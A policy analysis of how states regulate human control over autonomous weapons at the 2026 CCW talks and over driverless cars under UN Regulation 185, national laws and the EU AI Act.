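Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to search a district overnight and attack any truck that fits its profile of a military supply vehicle. The phrases that states and campaigners have proposed for the human role would have different implications for this mission.

"Meaningful human control" would commit the state to control that makes a real difference to the attack. Critics could say that the officer lacked such control because he or she approved the launch without knowing which trucks the weapon would find. The mission would not meet Article 36's original version, which demanded control over individual attacks. The ICRC still used the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its statement to the November conference. But there is no agreed definition, so a government that accepts the phrase can't be sure what it has promised.

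The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires judgement but does not mention control, and it lets the state that uses the weapon decide whether the overnight search involves enough judgement.

The December draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which adds control to judgement and makes both depend on the circumstances. What is enough on the open sea may not be enough in a district full of farms. The state still decides what the context requires, so "context-appropriate" alone is a weak commitment. The draft then listed more demanding measures, under which a state would have had to restrict the types of truck, the area, the hours and the number of attacks. However, it used the word "should" for these measures, which gives states more freedom than "must".

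By September the phrase had probably become "control and human judgment". The United States, Brazil, Singapore and Turkey all used that wording without mentioning context, though other delegations put the words in a different order. Dropping "context-appropriate" probably matters little, because states could interpret it as they liked. The new order may matter more, because "human" now clearly describes judgement but not necessarily control. Italy said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". A government could therefore argue that the munition's programmed boundaries supplied the control and the officer supplied the judgement at launch.

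Turkey added that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not demand "constant direct human control". If other states accept that reading, the overnight search is permissible whenever existing law allows it, and the phrase adds almost nothing. Human Rights Watch is more hopeful and reads the text as affirming the need for human control. The detailed measures will have to settle which reading is right, and Panama has already complained that some of the practical guidance is missing.

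### The 2026 Review Conference and the General Assembly vote

The parties met from 16 to 20 November for the Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked in a joint statement for a mandate to finish the negotiations within a year.

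Support for negotiating on the basis of the group's text had grown quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to do so in August, and the number was 76 by early September. Halfway through the conference, the campaign reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), which is slightly different from being ready to negotiate on that text.

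Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to give the expert group two more years. The group is to develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relying on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the task was to "elaborate" an instrument.

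RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules, and Reuters, as reported by Khaama Press, added Israel. In September, Lex International, a group that funds work on the issue, had also listed India among the main opponents of negotiations. India had asked for more time to deliberate and warned against the "stigmatization" of new technologies.

Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible (Anews). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only elements, without settling their legal nature. But the states that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still block a protocol in 2028.

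A month earlier, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The figure comes from the ICRC's statement after the conference, which mentions only the votes in favour. In 2025 the committee had passed a more cautious resolution with 156 votes, asking the expert group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots (2025)).

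General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't create binding law, so a state can vote for one without committing itself to much. An "instrument" also need not be a treaty. Both points may help explain why 163 states supported the resolution when the campaign counted only 98 in favour of binding rules.

### A treaty without the major powers

States frustrated with the consensus rule could negotiate elsewhere, as states have done twice before. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 states signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after talks under the convention stalled in 2006, and states adopted a treaty banning them in Dublin in 2008. The landmine treaty now has about 160 parties and the cluster-munition treaty about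 110. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither.

States can also get around a veto by going to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly voted to start the negotiations that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Ninety-eight states favour binding rules, so it looks realistic to find enough countries to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. It is less certain that a treaty would change much on the battlefield. Singapore's delegate said that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed out. South Korea warned against splitting the talks between forums, as did South Africa, which wants negotiations to begin.

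The earlier treaties had some influence even on countries that never joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, after foreign orders fell and the weapons became politically awkward. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and both Russia and Ukraine have used them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Governments that feel threatened enough to allow mines again may also be slow to give up drones that keep working when jammed.

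Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Anyone can recognise a mine when they see one, but footage of a drone strike rarely shows whether a pilot or the software chose the target. A treaty would need to require armies to record that choice and let outsiders inspect the records, which few armies would welcome during a war.

Panama raised a possible middle way, Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough to call one, although adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus.

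A treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks would most likely centre on a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The landmine treaty offers a model for such a ban, which would let states keep their defences against missiles. The treaty could bind perhaps a hundred countries and discourage some manufacturers and exporters, but for at least some years it would not restrain the United States, Russia or Israel. The Geneva talks could in principle lead to limits on all three, but so far these states have accepted little beyond what the law already requires.

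## Road law from the required driver to the safety case

In June 2026, governments voted in Geneva for common rules on self-driving cars, but they later would not agree there to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Before they could vote for the car rules, road law had to stop requiring a human driver in every vehicle.

### How the required driver became optional

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which more than 80 countries have joined, requires in Article 8 that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver". The driver must also be able to control the vehicle at all times. The rule was not written with software in mind, but it was an obstacle to self-driving cars.

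Governments relaxed the convention in two steps. An amendment that took effect in 2016 still required a driver but allowed systems that influence the driving, if they met UN vehicle rules or the driver could override them or switch them off. The second amendment, Article 34 bis, took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such vehicles operate. The exception applies only inside the country whose rules the car meets, so a driverless car permitted in Germany can't rely on that permission in France.

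Article 34 bis left open what the technical rules should be. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum supplied two sets with the same content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The regulation covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). (UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.)

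### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, describes most of what the manufacturer must provide.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides | How others can check it |
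|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures for managing risk from development until the vehicles leave the road | Regular independent audits, internal and external |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable within the operational design domain | The authority reviews it and can ask for demonstrations |
| Tests | Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with proof that the simulation is credible | The authority can run tests of its own or demand more |
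| Monitoring after release | Investigations and reports of safety problems | The authority receives the reports |
| Data storage | A record of what the system did, in a standard format | Investigators can download it |

The rules contain few numbers. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must try to make an unavoidable collision less severe. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains that the drafters relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark.

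The "competent and careful" driver is a stricter standard than human drivers in general. Waymo's published record doesn't show that its cars meet it, because its human benchmark includes careless drivers. The UK's *Proposal to address C&C driver provision* (2026) would let manufacturers choose their own method, such as modelling a reference driver or listing the behaviour to expect of one. Two companies could then meet the same standard by comparing their cars with quite different hypothetical drivers.

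The rules also cover mistakes that don't show up in crash rates. In comments to the US road safety regulator, the American consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) says the draft requires cars to respond properly to emergency vehicles and not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. A robotaxi could therefore break the rules by blocking an ambulance.

### Cars with nobody ready to take over

The rules distinguish driving features that depend on a "fallback user", who must take over on request (roughly Level 3), from features that do not (roughly Level 4). A car with a Level 4 feature may still have people in it, but the feature cannot depend on them to take over.

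SAE's *Proposal to clarify MRC for ADSF-2* (2026) would require both kinds of feature to try to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules once the car has left its operational design domain. It rejects the assumption, apparently made by some drafters, that a car could meet a lower standard for stopping safely in one of these cases.

UNECE's *Proposal on ADSF-2 post-collision behaviours* gives further guidance on what an empty car should do after a crash. It allows for cases in which the car has to move before anyone can verify that its driving system still works, and would let a police officer or other road safety agent drive it. Checking the driving system would not have been enough to protect the woman whom Cruise's car dragged in San Francisco, because somebody also had to find out that she was under the car.

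Roadside officials will often need to give a driverless car instructions. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should detect and respond to orders such as "pull over" or "avoid this road", whether given by siren, loudspeaker or written sign. The manufacturer may meet this requirement partly through remote workers.

### When the rules start and what they leave for later

On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations that they had six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN officials had first expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely because the parties that voted in June were unanimous. A single country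 can also opt out for itself.

The most awkward omission is remote assistance, which the drafters left for later. Companies may rely on remote workers to satisfy the rules, for example when a police officer gives an order, but the rules do not yet specify what those workers must be able to do. In October the United Kingdom proposed separating four remote activities: disabling a car's driving feature, monitoring a fleet, advising a car, and driving it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also suggested possible requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote support does not arrive. San Francisco's power cut is a good argument for such a requirement.

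The drafters also postponed changes to how a car hands control back to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) want the car to pause any film it is showing as soon as the handover starts, gradually reduce its own steering and braking, and take back full control if the person drives unsafely. These proposals are a good response to the finding that drivers need time after taking over before they can steer steadily.

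Japan has raised the problem that some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera image to steering, which makes mistakes harder to explain or reproduce. A safety case built on separate claims about perception and planning doesn't fit such a car well.

Drafts of the first amendments are due by January 2028 and the final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, national law has to cover what the existing rules leave out.

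### What the American vote means

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but Waymo does not have to follow it. The two UN instruments have the same content but belong to different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals of vehicle types. The 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada and China belong, has no such mutual recognition, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The 1998 agreement instead gives governments a common text to bring into their own law.

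Under the process described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start adopting all or part of the UN text, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the text into American regulations. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" is neither. American manufacturers also certify their own vehicles, whereas a European authority must examine a vehicle before it goes on sale.

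US regulators have been moving towards lighter rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes them pursuing "regulatory relief" for manufacturers in the first half of 2026. In July NHTSA began collecting comments for new guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on remote assistance, roadworks and emergency services. Waymo has had trouble with all three, but the guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

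In February Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace many of the differing state rules. Congress had apparently not enacted it by early December.

### Which human must be there

Countries that allow an empty driver's seat still want a person or company they can hold to account. They have chosen different ones.

| | People the law relies on | What they do | Who answers for the driving |
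|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A technical supervisor, who can be in a distant office | Approves manoeuvres, can switch the driving function off and contacts passengers | The vehicle's keeper must insure against harm; keeper, manufacturer and supervisor each have their own duties |
| Britain | A "user-in-charge" in some cars; a licensed operator for journeys without one | The user takes over on request; the operator looks after the journey | The company that obtained authorisation for the car |
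| California | Remote operators linked to the car | Monitor its status and talk to passengers and police | The company that holds the permit |

Germany's 2021 law requires a technical supervisor for every driverless vehicle. If the car cannot continue within its rules, it stops safely, proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the supervisor to approve it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road all the time. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. That would rule out many of the people who now help robotaxis elsewhere. But these qualifications don't settle how many cars one supervisor can handle, and engineers can fall behind on requests as easily as anyone else.

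Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without someone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. A Level 2 system cannot qualify because it needs a watchful driver. Once the government authorises a car, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

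The user-in-charge is largely immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is engaged. She is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts, and she loses the immunity if she ignores a transition demand for too long. This immunity is the most direct legal answer to the moral crumple zone, because prosecutors can't blame the nearest person for driving that she was not legally required to watch. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give regulators false or incomplete safety information, as Cruise did in the United States. Most of this is untested, because the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

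In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, and since 2025 the state has required companies to get authorisation before running commercial driverless services. California has required a permit for much longer. Its 2018 rules on driverless testing require a communication link between the car and a licensed remote operator. In 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed separate training rules for people who drive cars remotely and people who only give the cars advice. The UN rules still don't make this distinction.

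In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. Since July 2026 California law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The same law requires companies to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of receiving an official message. A notice carries no automatic fine, so its effect depends on what the department does with it. The department has a stronger sanction in its power over permits, which it used in November to take away Waymo's access to the freeways.

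China relies more on staffing rules. A transport ministry guide from December 2023 lets fully driverless taxis use remote safety staff if the city agrees, with at least one person for every three cars. Waymo has about 43 cars for each worker on duty. At the Chinese ratio, it would need about a thousand people on duty for its 3,000 cars, though the jobs are probably different because Waymo's workers wait for requests. In 2022, Shenzhen made the owner or manager of a driverless car pay for harm it causes. If a defect caused the harm, they can recover the money from whoever was responsible for the defect.

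China also voted for the UN rules. Its delegate had told the drafters in January 2026 that China's national regulation would build on their text and add "more detailed provisions", according to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Foreign companies that satisfy the UN text may therefore have to meet further requirements before they can sell in China.

### Objections to regulating by safety case

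Consumer Reports supports safety cases but fears that American ones would become "unreviewed self-attestations". A company would write the argument, judge it good enough and put the car on the road. NHTSA would look closely only after something went wrong. The group wants the agency, or independent experts, to assess the claims before the car is deployed.

Companies would design cars to pass a fixed test, and no list of tests includes every odd arrangement of cones and police cars. These are good reasons for asking for a safety case instead, but not for skipping independent review of it, because a bad argument can look thorough. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes even though the company had a safety case.

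Under Regulation 185 an authority can at least refuse approval, but it may not always know how to judge the evidence. A British paper from September, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in the regulation that have no corresponding assessment provisions. ETSC similarly objected that, under draft European rules, an audit might be the only check on whether a car can obey another country's traffic laws. It wanted assessors to test the car on that country's roads.

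The other main complaint is about data. Consumer Reports wants companies to report how far their cars drive themselves, since crash counts mean little without mileage. It also wants crash reports to include whether remote assistance was in use and whether the car had left its operational design domain. It argues that states and cities should be able to get this data too, because their police and fire crews deal with the cars. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents.

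Companies answer that some of this information is commercially sensitive, and reporting does take time. NHTSA has sought approval for shorter crash reports that concentrate on safety-critical information, which could be an improvement if they leave out trivial scrapes. But mileage is easy to report, and Waymo publishes its own without obvious harm to its business. Secrecy about how often remote workers step in is harder to defend, because without that number an authority cannot judge whether a company has enough remote workers.

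### Keeping a person in the lorry

Some legislators want to keep a human on board, at least in heavy vehicles. In California, Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry sponsored bills to require a trained safety operator in self-driving vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more. The legislature passed them in 2023 and 2024, with strong support from the Teamsters, the union that represents many lorry drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing in 2023 that state regulators already had enough authority to keep such vehicles safe. Under the Chinese guide of 2023, self-driving lorries should generally carry a safety officer.

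The sponsors argue that a loaded lorry can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes), so its mistakes are more likely to kill, and that driverless lorries threaten many jobs. The concern about jobs is legitimate, but it is a reason to help drivers or slow the change down, and it would apply just as much if the lorries never crashed.

Research on vigilance weakens the safety argument for requiring an attendant, because people are bad at tasks like watching a lorry drive itself along an empty motorway for ten hours. An attendant might still be useful after a breakdown, when someone has to put out warning triangles or tell the police what is in the trailer. Lawmakers could require an attendant for that work without assuming that she would notice a stopped car in time.

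The sponsors have a stronger argument about evidence. Waymo's record comes from cars on city streets and shows nothing about lorries on motorways. If a lorry company had driven a million miles with nobody on board and no fatal crash, the formula used for cars would let it be 95% confident only that its rate was below about 300 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about 275 times the national death rate. This doesn't prove that a human would make the lorry safer, but it does mean that the case for removing the human rests almost entirely on the company's tests. Legislators therefore have good reason to insist that someone else check those tests.

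### Why the EU AI Act's oversight rule applies to neither directly

The European Union's general rule on human oversight of AI, Article 14 of the AI Act, does not directly govern autonomous weapons or self-driving cars. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them.

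Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is the obstacle to applying the Act to weapons. Defence remains largely a matter for the member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on a system's use, so if a police force later adopts an army's software for identifying people in video, the Act applies to the police use.

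Cars are outside Article 14 for a different reason. Article 2(2) exempts products under certain older safety laws, including the two main regulations on approving motor vehicles, from nearly all of the Act. EU lawmakers did not want manufacturers to face two approval systems for one car. But the Act also amended those vehicle laws. When the European Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

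Any such duty would most naturally appear in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission amended it in March 2026. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the Commission could require remote staff who can stop a car instead of a driver inside it. It could also require enough remote staff to respond when a whole city loses power.
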